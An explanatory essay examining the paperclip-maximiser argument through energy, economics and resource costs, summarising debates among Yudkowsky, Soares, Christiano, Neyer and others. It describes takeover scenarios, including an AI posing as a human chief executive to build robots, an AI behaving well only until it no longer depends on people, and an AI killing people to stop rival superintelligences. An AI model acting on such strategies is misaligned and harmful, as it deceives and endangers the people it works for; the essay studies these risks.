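Critics disputed even the narrower claim. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, objected that voltage on a short wire rises along its whole length at once, so the wire does not copy a bit from one nanometre to the next. Another critic calculated that 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable loses about 0.06 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre as heat, compared with Cannell's claimed minimum of about 10. Wires inside chips do lose about 10 femtojoules or more, but the critic attributed this to engineering constraints rather than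 a law of nature. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports these arguments. The organiser who wrote it had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view but had become "much more skeptical", though they still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible.

Cannell may well be right that no AI could make itself a million times more efficient overnight on existing chips, but his argument from physics does not show that better hardware is impossible. The third premise doesn't need better hardware, because most of the energy that an optimiser could gain from people is energy they don't use for thinking. A machine as efficient as a brain would run on 20 watts, so the 2,300 watts that an average person uses would power about 115 such machines, before cooling and other overheads.

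### The claim that superintelligence needs too much energy

Other critics go further than Cannell and argue that a superintelligence could never get enough energy to exist. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, based their version on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and the computer needed more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. Scaled up to a human brain, the power comes to 2.7 gigawatts, against 12 watts for the real thing. After allowing for the simulation's slowness, Stiefel and Coggan concluded that a brain is 2.7 × 10¹³ times as efficient as a computer. (They made a slip in dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts, which makes this figure about four times too high.)

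They then estimated a superintelligence's power as

*E* = *B* × *f* × *G* × *m*

where *B* is the power of one brain, *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs for the same work, *G* is the number of people the machine has to match, and *m* is how far it has to surpass them. They set *m* at 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. To surpass all 8 billion people, the machine would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. Even to surpass one person it would need about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

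The answer depends almost entirely on *f*, and a brain simulation is a poor way to measure it. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would take far more energy than the calculator uses, but that doesn't make it hard to build a machine that adds. Sandberg notes that a person might take an hour to sum a list of a thousand numbers, while a computer takes almost no time. Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this objection. They agreed that a machine need not copy the brain's structure and that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of a thousand, but argued that the machine would still have to perform an equivalent amount of computation.

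The table shows the equation's results for two other values of *f*. The first, 30, comes from Cannell's comparison of a 10-watt brain with a 300-watt chip. The second, 0.17, comes from the ten-minute answer about vaccines, assuming the brain uses 12 watts.

| Basis for *f* | *f* | Power to surpass one person | Power to surpass 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed brain simulation | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 970 trillion W | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
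| Raw throughput of a 2021 chip | 30 | 1,080 W | 8.6 trillion W |
| One written answer | 0.17 | 6 W | 49 billion W |

The last row's 6 watts is too optimistic for a superintelligence, because there is more to human intelligence than writing short explanations. But the range is enormous, and only the top row puts superintelligence out of reach. On the middle row's estimate, a machine that had to outthink everybody at once would need nearly half of the world's entire energy supply, which averaged about 19 trillion watts in 2025, so energy could be a serious constraint. The machine might not have to outthink everybody, though. Eight billion people learn many of the same things separately and seldom work on the same problem, and Stiefel and Coggan themselves doubted that ten people think ten times as much as one.

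The AI systems of 2026 are a further test. With *G* and *m* both set to 1, Stiefel and Coggan's own value of *f* implies that a machine equal to one person would need about 17 times the world's energy supply. All the AI in use today runs on a share of that supply, including a model that helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis and another that chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. Stiefel and Coggan could reply that these are limited domains, which they had already said they would not count as evidence of human-level intelligence. Their definition of superintelligence would then stand, but their argument would be much less reassuring, because if a machine could design factories and take over power stations, it would not matter much whether its computations were as complex as a brain's.

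The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a similar argument some years earlier. He calculated that a computer with the brain's abilities would need more than 10 trillion watts, and that closing the gap would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or about 120 years at three years per doubling. Sandberg replied that efficiency had been doubling about every 1.57 years, which would shorten the wait to 63 years. He also objected that few AI developers expect to keep today's designs, and that a danger can deserve attention even if it is far off.

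### Using more energy instead

Efficiency limits how much thinking a machine can do with a given amount of energy, but the machine may be able to get more energy. Commenters on Cannell's posts pointed out that a data centre, unlike a brain, can expand for as long as somebody supplies it with chips and electricity. Cannell agreed that more hardware would help but thought adding it would take time, since Nvidia was then making fewer than a million of its best chips a year. He did not conclude that AI was safe, but if it does cause human extinction, he expects machines to do so by gradually outcompeting people economically.

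Inefficiency would also make that competition worse. The brains of 8 billion people use about 160 billion watts, less than 1% of the world's energy supply. A machine that computed as efficiently as a brain could do as much thinking as humanity with that much power, and might leave most power stations alone. If it needed 30 times as much, it would take a quarter of the world's supply, and people would notice the loss. At several hundred times, the whole supply would not be enough. The energy-limit argument is therefore reassuring only if thinking takes machines so much energy that they can never become dangerous. If it takes a lot of energy but not that much, they have more reason to take the energy people use. Sandberg considers energy estimates too loose to provide a reassuring limit.

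That reasoning assumes that the machine has a fixed amount of thinking to do. A paperclip maximiser has no such limit, so making it less efficient would only lead it to ignore the energy hardest to collect. Existing power stations would be among the last sources it gave up, because people have already built them.

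## Whether people would be replaced or kept for their usefulness

An optimiser that keeps power stations because they already exist might keep the people who run them for the same reason. But the fourth premise of the paperclip argument is that people are not the best use of the energy and matter they consume, which implies that the optimiser would not keep them for long. Usefulness could save people only if they did something for the optimiser's goal that nothing else could do with as little energy and matter.

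### Symmetry and chickens

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that an AI that valued simplicity would love humans because they are so good at simplifying things. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this a common mistake. It says that xAI, a company founded by Elon Musk, makes the same mistake in planning to keep people safe by building an AI that values truth. Because truth sounds noble enough to obscure the problem, the supplement applies the same reasoning to symmetry instead.

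An AI whose goal was symmetry could do better by replacing people than by keeping them for their symmetrical bodies or the car wheels they make. The same atoms could form far more symmetrical objects, and purpose-built factories could make more wheels. Even if the AI had an odd notion of symmetry that ranked the human body highest, it could do better by cloning the most symmetrical person alive and storing the clones wherever they needed the least space and food. Its goal would not favour the people who exist now, or anyone's freedom.

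Chickens illustrate the last step. Nobody has a more efficient way to make eggs than a hen, so farmers keep hens. Farmers who care mainly about the number of eggs keep them in very unpleasant conditions, and breeders have produced meat chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk. People push for better treatment because they care about chickens, since wanting cheap eggs gives them no reason to. Farm animals may also stop being useful. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed there will be many fewer cows.

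The chicken example is better evidence about how an optimiser would treat people than about whether it would kill them. Billions of hens exist because farmers still need them, and an optimiser that needed people would keep them too.

Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* argues more broadly that for any policy that treats people kindly and yields some paperclips, there will generally be an unkind one that yields more. Instead of trading with people for paperclips, the maximiser could take them apart and use their atoms in machines designed to make paperclips. Instead of keeping people in case their varied experience led to good suggestions, it could record the contents of their brains and simulate a much wider variety of minds. Arbital compares people who propose kind policies to an employee who tells the boss that a pay rise would be good for the company.

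The maximiser's best policy overall must yield at least as many paperclips as the best policy that is kind to people, because the maximiser could choose that policy too. But the best policy overall could itself be kind to people. Taking people apart yields more paperclips only if the maximiser can build their replacements before it breaks down.

### Workers who repair themselves

Mark Neyer, who had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, thought that the danger of breaking down could make an AI "extremely gentle". His *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022) criticises a formal model of resource acquisition in which nothing wears out. Real processors, memory chips and cooling pumps wear out, and the AI needs technicians to replace a failed processor, a factory to make the new one, international trade to deliver it and a power station that never stops.

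The AI would also find it hard to identify everything it depends on. A farmer with no obvious connection to a data centre may grow food for the people who make the data centre's pumps. The AI could destroy itself by underestimating what it depends on, whereas overestimating would leave some resources unused. Neyer concluded that the lowest-risk policy might be to look after all the complex agents around it. Copying itself would bring a new risk, since two copies might each decide that the other had gone wrong.

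Neyer also argued that people are very good machines. They repair and reproduce themselves, run on about 90 watts, and consist mostly of carbon and water, which are abundant in the universe. The same person can unplug a fibre-optic cable or debug a neural network. At Google, Neyer found that getting a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably was "really, really hard". A superintelligence could presumably do it, but Neyer asked why it would risk its own destruction to replace a supply chain that already works.

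A machine that cares only about making paperclips could still have reason to delay removing people. Suppose it expects to make paperclips at a steady rate for a billion years, and that removing people now would carry a one-in-ten chance of a permanent breakdown. Suppose also that it could remove them safely after a century. The machine should then wait, because waiting would reduce its total output by a ten-millionth, whereas acting now would reduce it by a tenth on average.

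The protection also depends on the machine understanding that it relies on the economy. Aaro Salosensaari, commenting on the essay, described an AI that copies itself into every available data centre without realising that this damages the economy that builds data centres.

### Replies to Neyer

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, agreed that the AI would try to minimise risk but thought this would lead it to replace people. Even a million years of delay is short on a cosmic timescale, so the AI could use reliable robots even if they took ten times as long as people over each job. Hobson imagined it hiding online, making money from computer games and running a small robotics company while posing as a human chief executive who works remotely. Its robots would copy themselves somewhere remote, and once they no longer needed human help, people would only be a threat to the AI.

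Hobson also disputed the idea that using people takes few resources. People take a long time to train, whereas a welding robot can start work as soon as it receives its instructions. They need shielding from nuclear reactors, and they cause trouble if badly treated and sometimes even when treated well. They also need plants for food, and Hobson estimated that photosynthesis is ten times worse than solar power, even if people eat only potatoes. Finally, he found it contradictory that the AI in the essay relies on people whose goals are completely different from its own but is afraid to make an exact copy of itself. He suggested that three copies could settle disagreements by majority vote.

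Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought Neyer had a good argument against suddenly killing people but not against gradually replacing them through automation. He wrote that people are cheap now but won't always be the cheapest option, and that automation would also reduce their power over decisions, which would suit an AI with different goals. He added that many rulers who needed cheap labour had enslaved people rather than treating them gently.

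Neyer welcomed the first point because gradual replacement would give people warning. One sign would be a sealed data centre where machines did all the repairs, using discarded electronics thrown in from outside. But Neyer doubted that anything could be vastly cheaper than people, since robots need scarcer materials and don't heal or copy themselves. Neyer accepted that enslavement was a risk but thought it would require a world government, because people elsewhere would otherwise keep attacking the AI's hardware.

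The point about materials is the weakest of these answers. A robot's metal can be recycled when it wears out, but a person needs food every day, including for the 20 or so years before they start work. Neyer's stronger point is that the AI would depend on people at first, and neither critic really refuted it. Hobson's AI also needs people until its robots can look after themselves. So the fourth premise may be false for a new superintelligence and become true later, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to behave well until then.

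### Comparative advantage

Some economists argue that people could keep a role even if machines were better at everything. They rely on the law of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in the nineteenth century. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* explains the law with two imaginary countries, one of which, Freedonia, makes both hot dogs and buns faster than the other.

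| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

In the last row, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both save time because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time each takes to make one, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Any exchange rate between those figures benefits both countries, and theirs is two buns per hot dog.

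The economics site Econlib describes a master weaver who is better than an apprentice at everything, including winding yarn onto bobbins. The apprentice winds the bobbins because an hour of the master's time is worth more at the loom. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* disputes a similar argument by the economist Noah Smith, who expects something such as chip manufacturing to limit the total amount of AI. Smith argues that if AI is scarce, its owners will use it where it is most valuable and leave other work to people.

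Ricardo's law compares trading with working alone, not with taking the other side's land. Yudkowsky's example is the European settlement of the Americas, where the existing inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more than their land to the settlers.

Suppose Freedonia becomes 60 times faster at everything, so that its hours in the table become minutes. Sylvania still saves five hours by trading, but Freedonia saves only one minute, in which it could make fewer than two more hot dogs. Freedonia could also now build far more productive factories on Sylvania's land, so the land has become more valuable to it, while the trade has not.

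### The fall in the number of horses

The law of comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee anyone enough to live on. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* illustrates this with a farmer who has a horse, a tractor and three acres to plough each day. In a day the horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while the tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

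If the horse ploughs one of the three acres, the tractor has time to haul another 10 ton-miles. The farmer should keep the horse if that haulage earns more than the horse costs to keep, and get rid of it otherwise. Ricardo's law doesn't imply that the haulage will earn enough.

For a long time new technology was good for horses. A horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times as much as one pulling a cart. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business but created so much local carrying that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Only a more general substitute, the internal combustion engine, made most horses redundant, and by 1960 the number in the United States had fallen by 85%. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which slowed the decline but did not stop it. Most of the jobs left, such as racing and pony rides, require an actual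 horse.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can drive tractors, own them, and spend what they earn from them on one another's services. Driving will not keep people employed if machines can do that better too. Ownership may protect people for longer, but only if the superintelligence respects property rights.

Many farmers also kept their old horses after buying machines because they were attached to them. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, only 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. A paperclip maximiser would have no such attachment to people.

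### The upkeep test

The farmer's calculation can apply to people, with energy in place of money. A person needs about 100 watts of food. If crops store 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, growing that food takes 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert 20% of sunlight would turn the same 10 kilowatts into 2 kilowatts of electricity. An optimiser short of sunlight would therefore keep a person only if they were worth more to it than the machines that 2 kilowatts could run.

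Farmland and solar farms both turn less sunlight into usable energy than the efficiency of a single plant or panel would suggest. *Designing the Crops for the Future; The CropBooster Program* estimates that temperate crops turn 0.5% to 1.3% of the sunlight they absorb into plant matter, but people eat only part of the plant, and fields stand bare for part of the year. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* puts the best commercial silicon panels at over 24%, but solar farms leave gaps between panels and lose energy to dirt, heat and wiring. Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021) found in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* that solar farms typically turn only 4.1% to 5.6% of the sunlight on their land into electricity.

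The table uses their figures for the edible energy in each crop. It assumes a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day, sunlight of 1,500 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year, and solar farms that convert 5% of that sunlight.

| Diet | Land needed | Sunlight stored as food | Electricity from a solar farm on that land | Electricity if 24% panels covered the land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 525 m² | 0.11% | 4.5 kW | 22 kW |
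| Potatoes | 435 m² | 0.13% | 3.7 kW | 18 kW |
| Maize | 277 m² | 0.20% | 2.4 kW | 11 kW |

The round figures overstated the output of both crops and solar farms, so the errors partly cancel. With today's solar farms, a person would have to be as useful as machines that use between 2.4 and 4.5 kilowatts to be worth keeping. With closely packed panels, the threshold is perhaps several times higher. Hobson overrated photosynthesis, because a solar farm collects nearly 40 times as much energy as a potato field of the same size.

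These figures cover only food and leave out the 2,300 watts of fuel and power that an average person also uses. An optimiser could also find food that takes less energy to produce. Leger and colleagues studied bacteria grown with solar electricity, which could convert up to 0.4% of sunlight into edible protein. If people could live on it, the threshold for a replacement would fall to about 1.2 kilowatts. The protein is meant as a supplement, but an optimiser might feed people little else, much as farms economise in feeding hens.

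Whether people are worth keeping depends on the work they do. A labourer can sustain about 75 watts of physical effort over an eight-hour shift, or 25 watts averaged over the whole day, while an electric motor powered from the maize field could deliver more than 80 times as much. People compare no better at writing answers. In the ten minutes a person might take to explain how vaccines work, electricity from the land that feeds them could power between 1,200 and 2,200 average ChatGPT queries. But if an AI has no robot that can re-seat cables, it can't replace a technician who does that job with spare electricity, so the technician is worth keeping however much land it takes to feed them.

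The test also assumes that sunlight or land is scarce, but neither is currently the main limit on solar power. Food production takes up a little over a third of the Earth's land, and much of the rest has no solar panels on it. A new superintelligence could expand for some time before it needed the farms, and in the meantime people would feed themselves without drawing on its resources. The test would become hard to pass only once the machine had used up the easier sites, and by then it would probably also have better robots.

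### Wages tied to the cost of computing

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has built a model of what people would earn if AI could do all valuable work. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading it as a formal version of the question of whether such an AI would keep people around to trade with, as people might conceivably trade with ants. For each kind of work, Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that

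work done = human labour + computing / *α*

where *α* is the amount of computing that replaces one unit of human labour. If an accountant's work takes 5 units of computing to replicate, employing the accountant frees those 5 units for something else, so in a competitive market the accountant earns what 5 units are worth. In an economy with 1,000 units of computing, that is about 0.5% of all income. If computing grows to a million units and the accountant's work still takes 5 to replicate, the share falls to 0.0005%.

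Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either ever more of it or an unlimited rise in its price. Energy production and science are likely examples. Other work, such as hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics, is supplementary. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. Leaving some of it entirely to people, as Ricardo's example might suggest, would hold back everything else, because the number of people is fixed while computing keeps growing. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people because, as Fortune (2026) summarises the argument, it "isn't important enough to bother replacing".

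In this model people's share of income falls towards zero, but total wages end up at least as high as before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines some workers moving to a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. If the economy is already using everyone efficiently, the move can't increase total output, so those workers must already contribute at least as much in the AI economy as they would in the zone. Since competitive wages equal contributions, total wages can't have fallen. Restrepo notes that the proof fails if production also needs some other scarce resource, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He expects AI to ease such shortages by expanding the supply of land and energy.

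Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. If replacing a person took that much computing, the upkeep test could be applied to his wages. The table gives the power needed on Nvidia's H100 chips and on chips 100 times as efficient, about the most improvement Cannell thought possible.

| Operations a second needed to replace a person | Power on H100 chips | Power on chips 100 times as efficient |
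|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 kW | 0.07 kW |
| 10¹⁸ | 700 kW | 7 kW |

With today's chips, both estimates are above the 4.5 kilowatts that a wheat diet requires, but with the better chips only the higher one is. However, a person who works 40 hours a week is working less than a quarter of the time, while the chips could do other jobs during the rest. Allowing for that reduces the 7-kilowatt figures to 1.7, which is less than any of the three diets requires. The brain estimates are very rough, but the calculation shows how better chips could push a person's earnings below the cost of their food without the person becoming any worse at the job.

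### Whether people would keep paid roles

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is more pessimistic than Restrepo because it expects land and energy to stay scarce. In its model, output depends on labour *L*, physical capital *K* (such as factories and roads), land *N* and a level of technology *A*:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *N*^*c*

The exponents are positive and add up to 1, and AI workers count as additional labour. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *k* while land and technology stay fixed, the formula implies that wages are multiplied by *k*^(−*c*). With *c* at 0.1, a thousandfold increase in workers and capital cuts wages in half, and a millionfold increase cuts them to a quarter.

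Better technology can outweigh this effect, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but probably not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below what people need to survive, because the workforce would shrink. If AIs can replace people, the wage floor depends instead on how much energy the AIs need. Epoch AI guesses that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. It adds that people need not starve if they can live on dividends, welfare or charity.

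Forecasts for the next few years are milder. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 and wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, but wages in other occupations grow faster. This fits Neyer's view that people are hardest to replace in physical work, though it is weak evidence about a world with capable robots.

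Restrepo expects live performance, hospitality and similar work to offer people stable roles even in the long run. That is plausible while people are the customers, since a hotel guest may well prefer a human receptionist. But a paperclip maximiser that controlled the economy's resources would pay only for work that led to more paperclips. Restrepo also assumes a market in which nobody can take what workers own, and a maximiser powerful enough to take it would not need to pay wages.

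Restrepo concludes that in such an economy "we would not be missed". He means that if half of us stopped working, living standards would hardly change, whereas today the economy would collapse.

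## What it would cost an optimiser to leave people alone

Even if nobody would miss us, an optimiser would need a reason to remove us. The fifth premise of the paperclip argument is that nothing outweighs the gain from taking the resources people use. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) predicts that a superintelligence with almost any goal would eventually divert those resources, perhaps by covering the Earth with data centres and power plants. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues that such a machine would be much more likely to cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because groups and species with conflicting goals have often managed to coexist. But in many of those cases neither side could take everything, whereas the fifth premise is about an agent that could. And an agent that ignored people would be safe only if its projects happened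 to leave the Earth habitable.

### Going to the asteroids instead

People and other living things are a poor source of energy and metal, so an efficient agent might leave them alone and mine the asteroids. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity also takes at least 63 megajoules, about three times the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel, so a factory that supplies spacecraft would do better on an asteroid.

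Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, replies that an agent indifferent to people could take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere. However much energy the Sun held, the agent would still gain from the biosphere if it got more energy than it used in collecting it. Soares recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. On that figure, the whole biosphere holds less energy than the Sun gives off in half a millisecond, so it would be worth taking mainly for an agent that did not yet have many other sources of energy.

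The asteroids also contain less material than the objection suggests. The asteroid belt has about 1/2,500 of the Earth's mass, and the Earth has half the combined mass of the four rocky planets. A paperclip maximiser might well start with the asteroids, but it would eventually have a use for the Earth's iron too.

Soares's better argument is that an agent that wanted a great deal of energy could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and the Earth would then freeze without the agent touching anyone. Leaving a gap for the Earth would take deliberate effort, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so a gap would not naturally stay in line with it. Heat from the collectors could also cook the Earth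 unless the agent aimed it elsewhere.

The Earth might not freeze. The collectors would have to get rid of the energy they used, and if they radiated it evenly, a planet outside the swarm would receive about as much power as before. But the power would arrive as infrared, which plants can't use, so crops would fail whatever the temperature.

### The price in sunlight

An optimiser that left people alive would give up a share of its resources, and the size of that share depends on how much people keep. Yudkowsky illustrates the share needed to leave the Earth its sunlight by comparison with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire who then had $170 billion. The table extends the comparison to smaller allowances, using a solar output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

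| What people keep | Power | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The energy 8 billion bodies run on | 800 GW | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |
| The world's energy supply in 2025 | 19,000 GW | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.8 cents |
| Sunlight on enough wheat to feed everyone | 720,000 GW | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 32 cents |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 174 million GW | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |

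The lowest estimate of the power an agent would give up to leave people alone assumes that it can turn its own power into food without losses. Leaving the Earth as it is would mean giving up more than 200,000 times as much power, mostly sunlight that falls on oceans, deserts and clouds.

Human wastefulness makes almost no difference at this scale. If everyone used as much energy as the average American, the figure in the second row would rise to about 3 cents. An optimiser that controlled the whole Sun would therefore save very little by replacing people with more efficient thinkers.

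Sparing people would hold an agent back most at the start, when it has not yet left the Earth and has the fewest resources. If it left people the whole of the world's energy supply, it would have to build its own power stations before it could do anything else.

### The price in matter

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks of human extinction, made a similar estimate for atoms. He assumed that the AI values every atom equally, can take planets apart and has not yet left the solar system. At 70 kilograms each, 7.5 billion people weigh about 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms. The planets weigh 2.6 × 10²⁷ kilograms, so human bodies make up 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of that mass.

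People also need somewhere to live, so Turchin imagined moving them to a space station with 1,000 times their mass, which raises the share to 2 × 10⁻¹³. If the AI needed 30 years to turn the planets into spacecraft, sparing that much matter would delay it by about 0.2 milliseconds. Turchin concluded that an AI with even a tiny reason to preserve people would not kill them for their atoms.

Letting people stay on the Earth would mean giving up 0.23% of the planets' mass, about ten billion times the mass of the space station. The Earth's share of the material a paperclip maximiser could use is probably higher, since Jupiter, the heaviest planet, is mostly hydrogen and helium. So an optimiser that wanted people to survive, but did not care where, would have a strong reason to move them off the Earth.

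### The price in lost time

An agent that planned to spread beyond the solar system might care more about lost time than about sunlight or iron, because the accelerating expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars.

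An agent that set out a year later would lose about one light year from that radius. Since a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, the share of the volume lost is three times the share of the radius lost:

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

The table applies this rate to other delays, assuming that the agent travels at close to the speed of light.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Stars lost |
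|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 20 million |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 15 billion |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 180 billion |
| 5.5 years | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 trillion |

On the same basis, Turchin's 0.2 milliseconds would cost the agent about one star.

The delay would come from having to expand without making the Earth uninhabitable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, wrote in a comment on Soares's post that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate, which he thought was a much more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

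Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. By a rough calculation, 64 times today's energy supply would produce heat equal to about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by roughly two degrees. An AI whose industry doubled every month from today's level would reach that point in six months. Four more doublings, by the tenth month, would warm the planet by tens of degrees. To keep people alive on the surface, the AI would have to move its growth into space before then.

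The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests that an AI might boil off the oceans to cool its computers. That would take as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in nearly 700 years, so the AI would need a much larger source of power. But people would die long before the oceans boiled, so the danger does not depend on the AI boiling them off completely.

Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI by something more like a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt gave similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thought keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, for example if it moved them into shelters and then wrecked the Earth. Preserving the Earth itself would take more, but probably still less than a billionth of all the resources the AI could ever reach. Storing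 people as uploads (computer copies of their brains) might take a trillionth.

### Whether an optimiser would pay a small price

Yudkowsky accepts that leaving people alone would take little from an optimiser, but he argues that an agent doesn't give up even a little without a reason. In his example, the billionaire Bernard Arnault would not send a stranger $77 merely because he could afford it. If Arnault gave his whole fortune away at random, $77 at a time, people would still be unlikely to benefit, because he could pay for only about 2.2 billion things and there are far more possible things than that. Yudkowsky says that whether Arnault would spend $77 on something depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on the size of his fortune.

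A paperclip maximiser does not want to spare people for their own sake. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries enough energy to make the steel for almost nine trillion paperclips a second. The maximiser would not dismiss these as a tiny fraction of its output, because it counts every paperclip equally. Unless sparing people led to extra paperclips in some other way, it would not give up even one paperclip to spare them.

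Christiano's objection concerns other kinds of AI. He estimates that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, equivalent to a delay of between five and a half years and two days. Even a slight wish for people to survive could outweigh such a small gain, and a slight wish for them to die would also matter more than the resources. Christiano therefore thought the argument should be about whether an AI would care about people at all and, if so, whether it would want them to live or die.

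He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People collectively spend much more than that on helping strangers they mostly don't care about and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI with similarly jumbled preferences might devote a similar share of its resources to us.

This depends on how the AI weighs its preferences. Suppose an AI controls resources *R*, sparing people costs it a fraction *f* of them, and it gives their survival a fixed value *v*. If it values each unit of resources equally, it spares people only when

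*v* > *f* × *R*

If the AI can reach 20 billion galaxies and sparing people means giving up a billionth of them, it would have to value people more than 20 galaxies. The more resources such an AI expects to gain, the less likely it is to spare them. If value instead grows with the logarithm of resources, losing a small fraction *f* of them reduces value by about *f*, however large *R* is, and people survive when *v* is greater than *f*. Christiano's argument therefore works well for an AI that devotes a fixed share of its resources to minor concerns, and poorly for one that would like people to survive but would prefer an extra galaxy.

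Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on more than the tone of their exchanges suggests. Yudkowsky notes that a superintelligence could keep everyone alive with 800 gigawatts if it wanted to. They disagree about how likely an AI is to want this.

### What slight concern might preserve

In a reply to Christiano, Soares said he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he expected it to prefer an improved copy to the originals. People who want to preserve nature might, given enough power, remove the parasites and the suffering, which would leave something other than the nature they started with. An AI might change humanity in the same way, and Soares did not count that as sparing us.

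*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the book's supplement, describes several ways in which slight concern could go wrong. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish within a small energy budget, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. The supplement offers these as illustrations rather than predictions, and they show that "caring a little" could mean many things.

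Christiano doubted that caring in a harmless way was such a narrow target. Someone who tries to help other creatures and finds that they hate the help will normally try something else, and most people who respect others' wishes leave them some freedom to run their own lives. Humans are the only known example of a highly intelligent species, and they care somewhat about weaker creatures although nobody designed them to. Christiano found it odd to be very confident that AIs would care a million times less. Soares was not persuaded that people would survive unaltered, but the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might warp people rather than kill them.

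The treatment of hens supports both of them to some extent, since most people care a little about chickens but more about cheap eggs. Slight concern for the weak protects them only while the strong give up almost nothing by acting on it. An AI with the Sun's whole output might lose little enough by leaving people alone for slight concern to protect them, but one still competing for power stations might lose too much.

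Greenblatt lists three other ways in which slight concern could fail:

- The AI might be impatient, so that a month's delay costs it much more than a millionth of everything it values. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to make a deal with people.
- Several AIs might be racing one another and unable to agree to slow down.
- The AI might simply never get round to it. Human organisations are bad at carrying out very small, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work.

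### Motives other than resources

An AI might also kill people because they were dangerous to it. Soares argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival. Killing everyone could be easier than monitoring people who were trying to evade it.

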